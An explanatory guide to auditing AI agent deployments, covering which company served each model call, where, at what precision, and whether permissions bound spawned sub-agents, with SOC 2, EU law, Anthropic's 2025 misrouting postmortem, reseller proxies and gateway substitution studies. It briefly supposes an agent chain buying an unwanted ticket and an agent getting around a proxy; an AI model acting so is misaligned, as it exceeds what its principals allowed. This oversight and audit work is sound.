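# Auditing AI agent deployments: which provider ran the model, where it ran, and whether controls reached every spawned agent

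## What the auditor has to establish

An audit of an AI agent deployment checks whether an organisation's agents used the models and companies the organisation promised, ran where it said they would, and stayed within their permissions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. An insurer might use one to read a claim, look up the policy and propose a payment. Organisations usually rent the models, often through intermediaries, and the agents may start other agents to do part of the work. A single answer can therefore depend on several companies, even though the organisation deals directly with only one or two of them.

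### The parts of a deployment

A request goes from the user, the person or organisation the agent acts for, to the agent program. The program decides what to do by making model calls, each consisting of one request to a model and the response. It sends every call to an endpoint, meaning a network address and a model name. The endpoint may belong to a gateway, an intermediary that forwards model calls to one of several inference providers. An inference provider is the company that runs the model, though it may rent the machines from a cloud company that owns the data centre. UiPath's *AI features and model routing*, the company's guide for administrators of its automation software, lists three routes within one product: GPT models through Microsoft's cloud, Gemini models through Google's and Claude models through Amazon's.

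The response returns to the agent program, which may then use a tool, such as a database or a payment service, or start a sub-agent to do part of the task. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a sub-agent solely by the fact that another agent, rather than a user, invoked it. A sub-agent can start sub-agents of its own. The delegation chain is the sequence from the responsible person through each agent to the final action.

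Three technical terms recur in almost every kind of audit evidence. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model responds. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file; in practice, any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signature can be valid even if the signed statement is false, so auditors need to know what the signer could observe.

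### Five claims in one sentence

When a supplier says "we use this model, in Germany", an auditor has to establish five things: which endpoint the program called, which company computed the response, which model that company used and at what precision, where the machine was, and under whose authority the agent acted. The auditor has to check each one separately, because the supplier can be right about one and wrong about another.

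The auditor has to establish which company ran the model, because the endpoint that received the request may belong to a different company. A customer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel, sends its requests to Microsoft. If the customer's administrator has enabled Claude models, Anthropic handles requests to those models as a subprocessor, Microsoft's term for a firm that a supplier engages to process customer data. A record that a request went to Microsoft therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft ran the model. The company can also change between tasks. According to Endicott, in *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*, users in a test programme can let Copilot choose automatically between GPT, Claude and Grok models. Software logs may not identify the company either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for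 recording what software does, includes a field for the provider's name but cautions that the value "may differ from the actual model provider", since many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced.

An auditor who knows which company supplied a model still has to establish which model it was. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own computer and found the model identifier in the outgoing request. Cursor then confirmed the origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that a Cursor executive put the base model's share of the total computation at about a quarter, with Cursor's own training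 making up the rest, and that Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor had left out the model's origin rather than swapped one named model for another, but a customer who knew it was paying Cursor could still have been wrong about which model it was using.

The same claim also covers precision, which is less visible. Quantisation means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run, and several providers may offer one open-weight model under the same name at different precisions. Pydantic's agent-building library lets a developer restrict a gateway to providers at chosen precision levels, and the permitted values include "unknown" as well as levels from 4-bit to 32-bit.

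The right model can also run in the wrong region. When a customer's region has no endpoint for a model, UiPath temporarily routes the data to a region that has one. According to GitLab's *AI Gateway*, a model may also run in a different place from the gateway. GitLab runs gateways in North America, Europe and Asia, but the outside companies that supply the models decide where those models run. Customers cannot directly trace a request to a region, though GitLab's support staff can consult logs that help identify it.

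Some gateways make firm promises about where they send requests. According to OpenRouter's *Sovereign AI*, a request sent to OpenRouter's European address fails with an error if no eligible provider in the region can serve it. "Europe" here includes the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, so an accurate statement that OpenRouter kept a prompt in Europe doesn't show that the prompt stayed in Germany. OpenRouter may also hold billing records and security logs in the United States.

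Finally, an action may be unauthorized even when every machine is where it should be. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without records that link the request, each delegation and the purchase, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault. Payment systems have the same weakness, because a conventional log records "payment executed" without clearly linking it to the approval behind it.

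### Why the answers matter

Data law is the most familiar reason to establish which company ran a model and where. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, and an insurance claim may contain medical details as well as a name and address. The operator matters as well as the machine's location, because the company may be subject to a foreign government's laws. *Rabobank invests €2 billion in AI, but privacy risks loom* (2026), an IO+ news article about a Dutch bank where one employee in three has a full Copilot licence, argues that Microsoft remains subject to the US CLOUD Act even when data is stored in European data centres. Under that act, American authorities can demand data that American firms hold abroad. Lawyers need to know both the company and the place before they can assess whether a given use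 is unlawful.

Contract terms depend on the same facts, which can change. Customers who chose Claude models in Copilot used to do so under Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft has withdrawn that option and now covers the models under its own product terms and data protection addendum. In mid-2026 its documentation still placed the processing outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, announced on 5 November that the models would come inside the boundary. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) added that Microsoft would switch them on by default on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them. An auditor examining the last quarter of 2026 may therefore need different answers for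 different weeks, even though the customer's staff used the same product throughout.

The third reason is that safety and quality test results hold only for the version tested. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) measured how much can go unnoticed when a provider compresses a model. Its main experiment gave the same prompts to builds of one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, ranging from full 16-bit precision down to about one bit per weight. Scores on the usual safety checks barely changed. At every compressed level, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests, and its score for avoiding biased options in multiple-choice questions stayed near 0.97. But on open-ended questions in eight languages, a judge model from an unrelated family found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the 4-bit build, 26.7% from an intermediate build and 26.6% from the 1-bit build.

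Those figures show that a model can pass the standard checks and still produce unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. They do not show that compression caused the stereotypes, because the three rates are nearly flat and the series starts with a build that is already compressed. Ferrara calls the rise with compression provisional. A smaller judge from the same family as the tested model did record a rise (0.042, 0.053, 0.078), and both judges recorded one on a second set of open-ended prompts, where the independent judge's rate went from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that individual answers change. In its study of 50 quantised models, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased after quantisation while the overall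 bias score stayed the same. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also warns deployment teams against accepting a good general quality score in place of a direct safety test.

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara's measurements of the builds may matter more to an auditor than the bias rates. The "4-bit" build held 5.235 bits per weight and the "2-bit" build 2.789, because the compression software leaves some parts of the model at higher precision. Across the builds, labels overstated the compression by 11 to 40%. Even identical weight files can still run differently, because the serving software and hardware determine whether the multiplications use 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Ferrara recommends that every evaluation record the precision and configuration of the build it covers, so that an auditor can at least compare that record with what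 the provider serves.

### An invented insurer

The following invented case involves all of these claims in one audit. A German insurer runs an agent that handles insurance claims and makes 1,000,000 model calls a quarter. The parent agent, which receives each insurance claim and proposes a decision, makes 400,000 of them to a closed-weight model. It starts three sub-agents, which together make the other 600,000 calls to an open-weight model through a gateway. The insurer wrote two of the sub-agents. The third belongs to an outside vendor, and the insurer does not control its program. The contract names both models and requires processing in Germany.

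What the auditor can certify will differ between these groups of calls. Only a few companies could have computed the responses to the 400,000 parent calls, but the auditor can't compare the model against its weights, because only the developer and those it shares them with have them. The auditor can download the open-weight model's weights, but the gateway may have spread its 600,000 calls over several providers, at several precisions and in several countries. The vendor's sub-agent also raises a question of authority. If the insurer forbade its parent agent to send medical records outside the company, somebody has to show that the same limit bound the sub-agent, which the insurer did not write.

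### What to ask of any piece of evidence

The auditor may receive SOC 2 reports (accountants' reports on a service company's controls), log files, signed records, and the results of substitution tests, which look for signs that an endpoint serves a different model from the one named. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible audit, including that the evidence covers the agent's whole life cycle, allows the auditor to attribute responsibility, and has kept its integrity. To assess a single piece of evidence, the auditor mainly needs to answer three questions.

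The auditor has to establish who produced each record. The insurer's agent program can record the endpoint it called, but not the machine behind the gateway, and the program is itself under audit. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records of its own activity can provide useful operating data, but not proof that would bind the agent before a third party. They want tools and services to keep their own records of each request as it arrives.

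The auditor has to establish what a piece of evidence links together. An invoice may link an account to a model name and a monthly total without linking a particular response to a particular machine. Evidence may also cover less than it seems to. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) cite a company that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page; 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A hash of such a reading is correct, and anyone may sign it, but it is evidence about only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the record's maker left out.

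The auditor has to establish who could have falsified the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it withstands. An agent's own account withstands none. A log the provider controls is safe from the agent but not from the provider. If an outside witness holds a hash of the log, the provider can't change an entry unnoticed, but it could have written a false entry in the first place. Only grade 3 evidence, which protected hardware creates as the computation runs, also guards against false entries, assuming nobody has broken the hardware. In the insurer's case, a log from the gateway could cover all 600,000 sub-agent calls, but the gateway company would be best placed to alter it.

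## What existing audits and certificates show

Before collecting new evidence, an auditor usually reads the documents suppliers have already sent, most often a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports, and an independent accounting firm examines the supplier and signs the opinion.

### How accountants produce a SOC 2 report

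The supplier's managers first write a description of the system, covering the service, the software, people and data behind it, and the company's main commitments to its customers. They then choose the categories the report will cover. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) sets the criteria that controls must meet in each category, for example that the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a good control would often have. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls needn't address every point if they materially meet the criterion.

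The accountants then test the controls. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. Type 2 reports commonly cover three to twelve months. If the supplier changed its software 600 times in that period, the accountants might pick 25 changes and check whether each was approved. If all 25 were, that would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 11% of the 600 changes lacked approval. This is useful evidence that the supplier usually approves changes, but it gives little assurance that any particular change was approved.

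The quality of the tests varies. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns about reports in which the accountants mainly asked staff questions instead of inspecting evidence, and about the "test of one", in which they looked at a single instance. Inspecting one security alert shows that the alarm system exists, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts throughout the year. Kindem's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's effort to have peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, press for rigour and for tests that fit the client.

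The supplier also decides much of what the accountants test. AICPA's *Mapping* (2023), which compares the criteria with a list of cloud security controls, describes the criteria as outcome-based, meaning that accountants assess whether controls give reasonable assurance of meeting objectives that management has set. If a gateway company has not committed to serving a model at 16-bit precision, its accountants have no reason to check the precision. A customer who cares about precision should get the commitment into the contract and the system description before the examination period starts.

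The supplier's last important choice is how the report treats subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the subcontractor's part of the system, the subcontractor's managers sign their own statement, and the accountants test the subcontractor's controls too. Under the carve-out method, the description states what the subcontractor does and which controls the supplier assumes it has. The accountants don't test those controls. They test only how the supplier monitors the subcontractor, which it typically does by reading the subcontractor's own SOC 2 report once a year. Suppliers usually carve out large cloud companies, which have little reason to open their data centres to every customer's accountants.

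### Reading the gateway's report for the insurer

Suppose the gateway company in the insurer's case supplies a Type II report that covers a full year, lists no exceptions, and carves out the inference providers.

The report describes the gateway's endpoint and covers who may change the software behind it. It doesn't cover which endpoint the insurer's agents called, because that depends on the insurer's own settings. SOC 2 reports list such matters as "complementary user entity controls", which the customer has to get right for the supplier's controls to work.

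The description might list eight inference providers. The gateway routes each call to one of them based on price, speed and availability, so two calls a second apart can go to different companies. An auditor can use the list to identify which providers could have computed a response, but needs a record of the individual call to establish which one did.

A report that carves out the inference providers doesn't cover the model or its precision, because those providers load the weights and choose the precision. An inclusive report would help somewhat, because the accountants would then test whether each provider approves changes to the models it serves, though they would still sample approvals rather than responses.

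The audit gives slightly better evidence of where the model ran. The accountants can test whether the gateway's region setting blocks providers outside Germany, but that test relies on the gateway's list of where its providers are. The machines belong to the carved-out providers or to cloud companies they rent from.

Authority is the hardest of the five to find in the report. Accountants usually test access by taking a list of accounts and checking that someone approved each one and that managers reviewed the list every quarter. A sub-agent that runs for twenty seconds between two reviews may never appear on the list. A sub-agent may also work under its parent's account, so that the list shows one account where dozens of agents acted. The outside vendor's sub-agent isn't part of the gateway's system, so the insurer would need a separate report from that vendor.

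Switching every supplier to the inclusive method would fill some of these gaps, but the largest would remain. A SOC 2 report covers controls rather than individual computations, so an auditor could issue a clean opinion even if several thousand of the sub-agents' 600,000 calls had gone to the wrong place.

The auditor still needs the SOC 2 report, because almost every other kind of evidence depends on the controls it does cover. An auditor can place little trust in a call log that any engineer can edit, or in a signed record whose signing key sits in a shared folder. Recording a hash of the model's weights helps only if the company controls which files its staff can load. The SOC 2 criteria cover access, change management and vendor oversight. A competent Type II examination tests all of these controls over months, and an outside auditor would rarely have the resources to repeat that work.

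The insurer's auditor therefore needs to know whether the examination covered the logs and keys. KPMG advises customers to check that the report covers the particular systems, services and locations they rely on. It also gives an example of misleading coverage, in which a compliance tool may confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors, but nobody has checked that it monitors every relevant database. The auditor should look for the gateway's call log by name in the system description. If it isn't there, the clean opinion probably doesn't cover it.

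### Whether SOC 2 has criteria for AI

As of late 2026, the AICPA had no AI-specific Trust Services Criteria in force. The current text is the 2017 edition with points of focus revised in 2022, and AI is not one of its five categories. Accounting firms have been fitting AI into the general criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, for example, places AI risks under headings such as risk assessment, which come from the general internal control framework that the criteria are based on.

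This may change soon. The AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria in October and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November it also proposed new criteria for the system description, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported. Before the draft appeared, KPMG wrote in *The future of SOC reporting* that it expected "new or enhanced considerations for emerging technologies and AI". But a consultation draft isn't binding, and general considerations for AI might not cover which company served a call.

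*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a SOC 2 report combined with AIUC-1, the underwriting company's standard. An ordinary SOC 2 report doesn't include this certification, and an auditor who receives the combined report should check which tests the assessors ran before giving it more weight than an ordinary one.

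### Guidelines and standards written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security controls for cloud services, has written audit steps for companies in the insurer's position. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to check whether the customer's policies include regular verification of where its AI data resides and whether keeping it there complies with local law. It also tells them to confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on audits its providers commissioned. But the step on location only covers policy. It gives no method for finding out where the data is, and a model may process the data somewhere other than where it resides.

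In several other steps, auditors are to ask how the customer keeps its assurance current when a provider updates or retrains a model, and whether the customer has a process for reviewing new model versions. These would have been useful questions for Cursor's customers in March 2026, but they work only for changes that the provider announces.

The Alliance also has a control called "Agents Security Boundaries". In its five steps, customers set a policy on the use of agents, train staff, approve agent tools after a risk assessment, monitor their use, and get documentation from vendors of what their agents can do. An auditor could check all five for the insurer's parent agent without learning whether the ban on sending medical records outside the company reached the vendor's sub-agent.

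ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly surveillance visits. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects including impact assessment, data quality, the AI system life cycle and supplier relations. The organisation selects the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others in a statement of applicability, so anyone auditing a deployment should ask for that statement along with the certificate.

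One of the controls is closely related to the insurer's problem. It requires the organisation to decide at which stages an AI system should record event logs, which must at least include when the system is in use. The control largely leaves the contents of the logs to the organisation. A gateway company could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its logs omitted the inference provider's name, as long as it had decided on its logging through a proper process.

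### What the law requires companies to record

Three EU laws require records that bear on the insurer's agent. None of them expressly requires a record of which company computed which response.

The EU AI Act covers logging in the most detail, but its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and for the uses listed in Annex III they start in December 2027. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events are the ones relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, the supplier's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring during use. (In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and may not be the inference provider.) The Act specifies minimum log contents,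 such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The insurer would have to keep its agent program's log, but the Act wouldn't oblige it to obtain the gateway's. An auditor who examines the first quarter in October may also find that the insurer has lawfully deleted all its logs from that period.

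The insurer's agent may not be high-risk. Annex III includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling. The insurer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that an agent that only proposes claim payments falls outside the list, in which case these duties wouldn't apply.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is probably of more immediate use. Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for information technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the register must also cover the subcontractors that effectively underpin it. Article 30 requires contracts to state the regions or countries where the supplier and its subcontractors will provide the service and process the data, and the supplier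 must give notice before changing them. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the firm, or an auditor it appoints, rights of access and inspection.

The register lists companies and countries that the auditor can check other evidence against. If a call log names an inference provider missing from the register, the auditor has a finding without further testing. But the insurer fills in the register from its contracts and from what suppliers tell it, so the register records what the parties agreed, not the path any call took.

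The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has similar rules. A company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's written authorisation, which can be general, before it brings in another processor, and it must impose the same data protection duties on that processor. A transfer outside the European Economic Area needs a legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. Under Article 30, the insurer's record of its processing must identify the countries to which it transfers data. The record may list recipients by category, however, so an entry reading "cloud and AI service providers" can satisfy the regulation without showing the auditor which company read a claimant's medical file.

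### Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that some customers' requests went to servers set up for a different job in August and September 2025. These customers had called the right endpoint, and an Anthropic model had answered. No contract, register or certificate would have revealed the error.

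Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of its Claude Sonnet 4 model that could take in up to a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. From 5 August, its routing software sent some ordinary, short requests to those servers, which made the responses worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

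Misrouting was less common for customers who reached the same model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The peak for Sonnet 4 requests overall was nearly 90 times the peak on Bedrock, although the model name was the same. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and all of Bedrock by 18 September.

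Two other faults overlapped with this one. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's TPU chips, and the model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September. Also on 25 August, they deployed new code for choosing each next token, which exposed a fault in the compiler for those chips. The fault could make the system drop the most probable token. It changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it. They had added it to fix a related problem, caused by running steps of one calculation at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision.

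Anthropic took weeks to find these faults, although it owned the servers and had good reason to look. Its usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic says the faults alone caused the decline and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It has since promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

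An accountant sampling software changes that summer might well have picked the load-balancing change of 29 August, found a proper approval behind it, and recorded no exception. Sampling the calls themselves would have been better, but only with a large sample. Even if the auditor could tell for certain which calls had gone to the wrong server, 25 random calls would have had only an 18% chance of including one at the initial rate of 0.8%. A 95% chance would have required about 373 calls. Misrouted calls also clustered by user, because once a request had reached a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. An auditor testing from a single account could therefore have made hundreds of calls and seen nothing wrong while another customer repeatedly got poor answers.

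## Recording which provider handled each call

The organisation that deploys the agents can build much of the record of individual model calls that contracts and SOC 2 reports lack. It lists the endpoints its agents may use, sends all their outbound traffic through one exit, logs every model call, and compares the log with network records and invoices.

### Approved endpoints and a single exit

The list should include each endpoint's address, the company that operates it, the models the agents may request there and the contract that covers it. The insurer would list the closed-weight model's endpoint and the gateway's, along with the inference providers and countries the insurer has agreed to for the gateway.

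The insurer then sets up its network so that the machines running its agents can reach the internet only through a proxy, a server that forwards traffic for other machines. The proxy blocks connections to addresses that aren't on the list. For each connection it allows, it records the time, the machine that connected, the destination and the amount of data. Keeping the API keys (the passwords that endpoints require) on the proxy also helps, because an agent that gets around the proxy then has no key to use.

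A proxy must decrypt traffic to count model calls, since one connection may carry hundreds of them. It can then count the calls and record their contents without relying on the agent program, but the insurer would have claimants' medical details in one more system to protect.

*Free tokens for sale* (2026), by the identity-software company Okta, describes how programs can end up sending requests to endpoints that nobody approved. Okta found more than half a dozen services reselling access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, tells customers to change a few settings so that Claude Code sends its requests to the reseller instead of Anthropic. The reseller spreads the requests across accounts that hold free credit, such as the $100 Amazon gives new cloud customers, and advertises prices at 5–15% of the official rate. Its operators accidentally exposed a page showing 881 users, 872 of them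 active. Another service, Ecomagent, attributed its low prices to start-up credits and had just under 1,000 users.

The operator of such a service can read every prompt, and Okta warns that it may deliver a cheaper model than it advertised. Even if the operator forwards every request to Claude, and a test of the model's behaviour would therefore find nothing wrong, the requests go through a stranger's account under a contract the customer has never seen. The insurer's proxy would block the connection because the reseller isn't on the list. The proxy wouldn't protect the insurer if the vendor ran the sub-agent on the vendor's own machines and used a reseller there, so the insurer should require the vendor to send those calls through the insurer's proxy or run an equivalent proxy.

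### What to log for each call

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists standard field names for recording model calls, but the names aren't final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The provider field, formerly "gen_ai.system", is now "gen_ai.provider.name". The project told makers of existing logging software not to switch versions by default, so one quarter's logs may contain both names. An auditor who searches for only one could miss many calls.

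| What to keep | Field name | Who supplies the value | Does the provider or gateway merely assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested model | gen_ai.request.model | The agent program | No |
| Returned model | gen_ai.response.model | Whoever answered | Yes |
| Provider | gen_ai.provider.name | The logging software, on its best knowledge | Often a guess by the customer's own software |
| Address called | server.address | The agent program, or the gateway if it reports an address behind it | Only in the gateway's case |
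| Region | No generative-AI field | The provider or gateway | Yes |
| Request identifier | gen_ai.response.id | Whoever answered | Yes |
| Token counts | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | Usually whoever answered | Yes, though the customer can partly recount |

Software can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still omit what an auditor needs most. An earlier version of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* required only the type of operation and the provider in every record. It recommended the returned model, the identifier, the token counts and the address, but did not require them. The insurer should make all of these compulsory in its own logging rules and add a field for region.

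The provider field can mislead because it also indicates which company's format the record follows. If an employee pointed a Claude program at Poison Claude, the log would probably still list the provider as "anthropic", and only the address would reveal the reseller. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the server behind any intermediary if that address is available, so the address field may contain either the address the program connected to or one the gateway reported. The insurer should keep these two addresses in separate fields.

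The insurer should also generate its own identifier for each request, because the service that responds controls the identifier it returns. Returned identifiers can still give clues about the provider. Okta noticed that a sample response on Ecomagent's website had an identifier starting with "msg_vrtx", which pointed to Google's Vertex AI platform. When Okta tested the service, no response had that prefix.

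The customer can recount the tokens in any text it sent or received if it has the model's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. It can't recount the tokens in reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't show. The conventions make logging full prompts and responses optional because these texts often contain personal data. The insurer could put hashes of the texts in the main log and keep the texts themselves in a more restricted system.

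### What a TLS certificate shows

Agents normally connect to endpoints using TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. At the start of a connection, the server presents a certificate, which links a domain name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority. The server also signs part of the opening exchange with the matching secret key. If both signatures are valid, the server holds a key certified for that name, so the insurer can establish that it reached the gateway's address and not an impostor's.

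The certificate can't show who computed the response, because the gateway opens a separate connection to an inference provider and only the gateway sees that provider's certificate. The machine that answers the connection may also belong to another company. Poison Claude's main website, for example, was behind Cloudflare, whose machines answer connections for its customers. Okta traced the service to a hosting company in Mumbai only because the operators had forgotten to hide a second address. Certificates don't establish location either, since a company can install the same one in several countries.

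TLS also gives the insurer little evidence it could show to a third party. After the opening exchange, both sides encrypt and check messages with the same secret keys, so the insurer could have forged any response in its recording of the traffic. To prove what the gateway sent, the insurer would need the gateway's signature on the response itself.

### Comparing the log with network records and invoices

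The insurer should match its log against the proxy's records call by call if the proxy decrypts traffic, and otherwise by time, machine and destination. It can then check both against the invoice. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected cost of a call as follows:

expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

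Cached tokens are parts of the input that the provider has recently processed and charges less for.

Suppose the gateway bills the insurer €678 for the sub-agents' 600,000 calls, but the logs from the insurer and the vendor contain only 580,000. The logged calls used 1,160 million input tokens, of which 290 million were cached, and 174 million output tokens. At invented prices of €0.40 per million uncached input tokens, €0.10 per million cached and €1.60 per million output, they should have cost €348 + €29 + €278.40, or €655.40. The remaining €22.60 is what the 20,000 missing calls would cost at the same average.

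If the proxy's records include the missing calls, one of the insurer's programs made them without logging them. If not, the calls came from the vendor's machines or from someone using a copied key, or the gateway's billing is wrong. An auditor who checked only the insurer's log would not have known that any calls were missing.

### How ten gateways performed

In a study for the 2026 ACM Internet Measurement Conference, Lin and colleagues found that a correct invoice is weak evidence of which model answered. Using the developers' own services, they asked 24 models 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. They then trained software to recognise each model from features such as the correctness of its answers and the length of its reasoning steps. Finally, they asked models offered by ten unnamed commercial gateways each question five times, collecting 275 responses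 per model.

The software recognised 97.1% of GPT-5's responses as GPT-5 when they came through OpenAI's own service. Nine of the gateways offered the model, and their scores ranged from 13.1% to 97.1%, with four below 71%.

These scores aren't substitution rates, because a gateway that added hidden instructions or cut prompts short might also make a genuine GPT-5 response harder to recognise. The researchers tested at one point in time, so a gateway may have improved or got worse since. But a score of 13.1% is so far below the official service's that a customer of that gateway should assume something is wrong until its operator explains the result. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that a gateway may replace the model on only some requests, so a high score leaves some doubt too.

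For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. One charged 7.6% more, and another 62.8% more. The gateway with the lowest recognition score, 46.9%, charged the expected amount, while the one that overcharged by 62.8% scored 90.2%. An auditor therefore can't substitute one check for the other.

The invoice check also relies on the gateway's own token counts. One gateway reported 365,097 output tokens for questions that took 201,060 through OpenAI's service. Its invoice still matched the expected cost because the researchers calculated that cost from the gateway's count. By recounting the tokens, an auditor could tell whether the count was inflated or the output was unusually long.

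Some of the study's other signals could be logged with each call, including the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI's service returns, a code that typically changes when the underlying model does. In repeated 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues saw one fingerprint through OpenAI and four through one of the gateways. At that gateway, the model passed only 6 of 15 checks on facts from earlier in the conversation, compared with 15 of 15 at OpenAI. Model switching or silent shortening of the conversation could explain the difference. The gateway could also change the fingerprint, so logged fingerprints can give auditors reason to suspect a gateway but can't prove that it ran the right model.

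### Making changes to the log detectable

These comparisons are reliable only if nobody has edited the log since it was written. A hash chain makes edits harder to hide because each record's hash is calculated from that record and the previous record's hash.

In this example, a two-digit number records each of four calls. The first digit identifies the provider and the second the country, with 1 for Germany and 2 for Ireland. A toy hash starts at zero. Each new hash is the previous hash times 10, plus the new record, reduced to its remainder after division by 97. The insurer's contract requires processing in Germany, so an engineer later changes the record of call 3 from 32 to 31.

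| Call | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 21 | 34 | 21 | 34 |
| 3 | 32 | 81 | 31 | 80 |
| 4 | 11 | 45 | 11 | 35 |

If the engineer changes only the record, it no longer matches its stored hash of 81. But an engineer who controls the whole log can recalculate the last two hashes too, and the altered chain is then perfectly consistent. Only someone who had already kept the final value of 45 could detect the change. (It's easy to find other records that give the same result under the toy formula. Real logs use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.)

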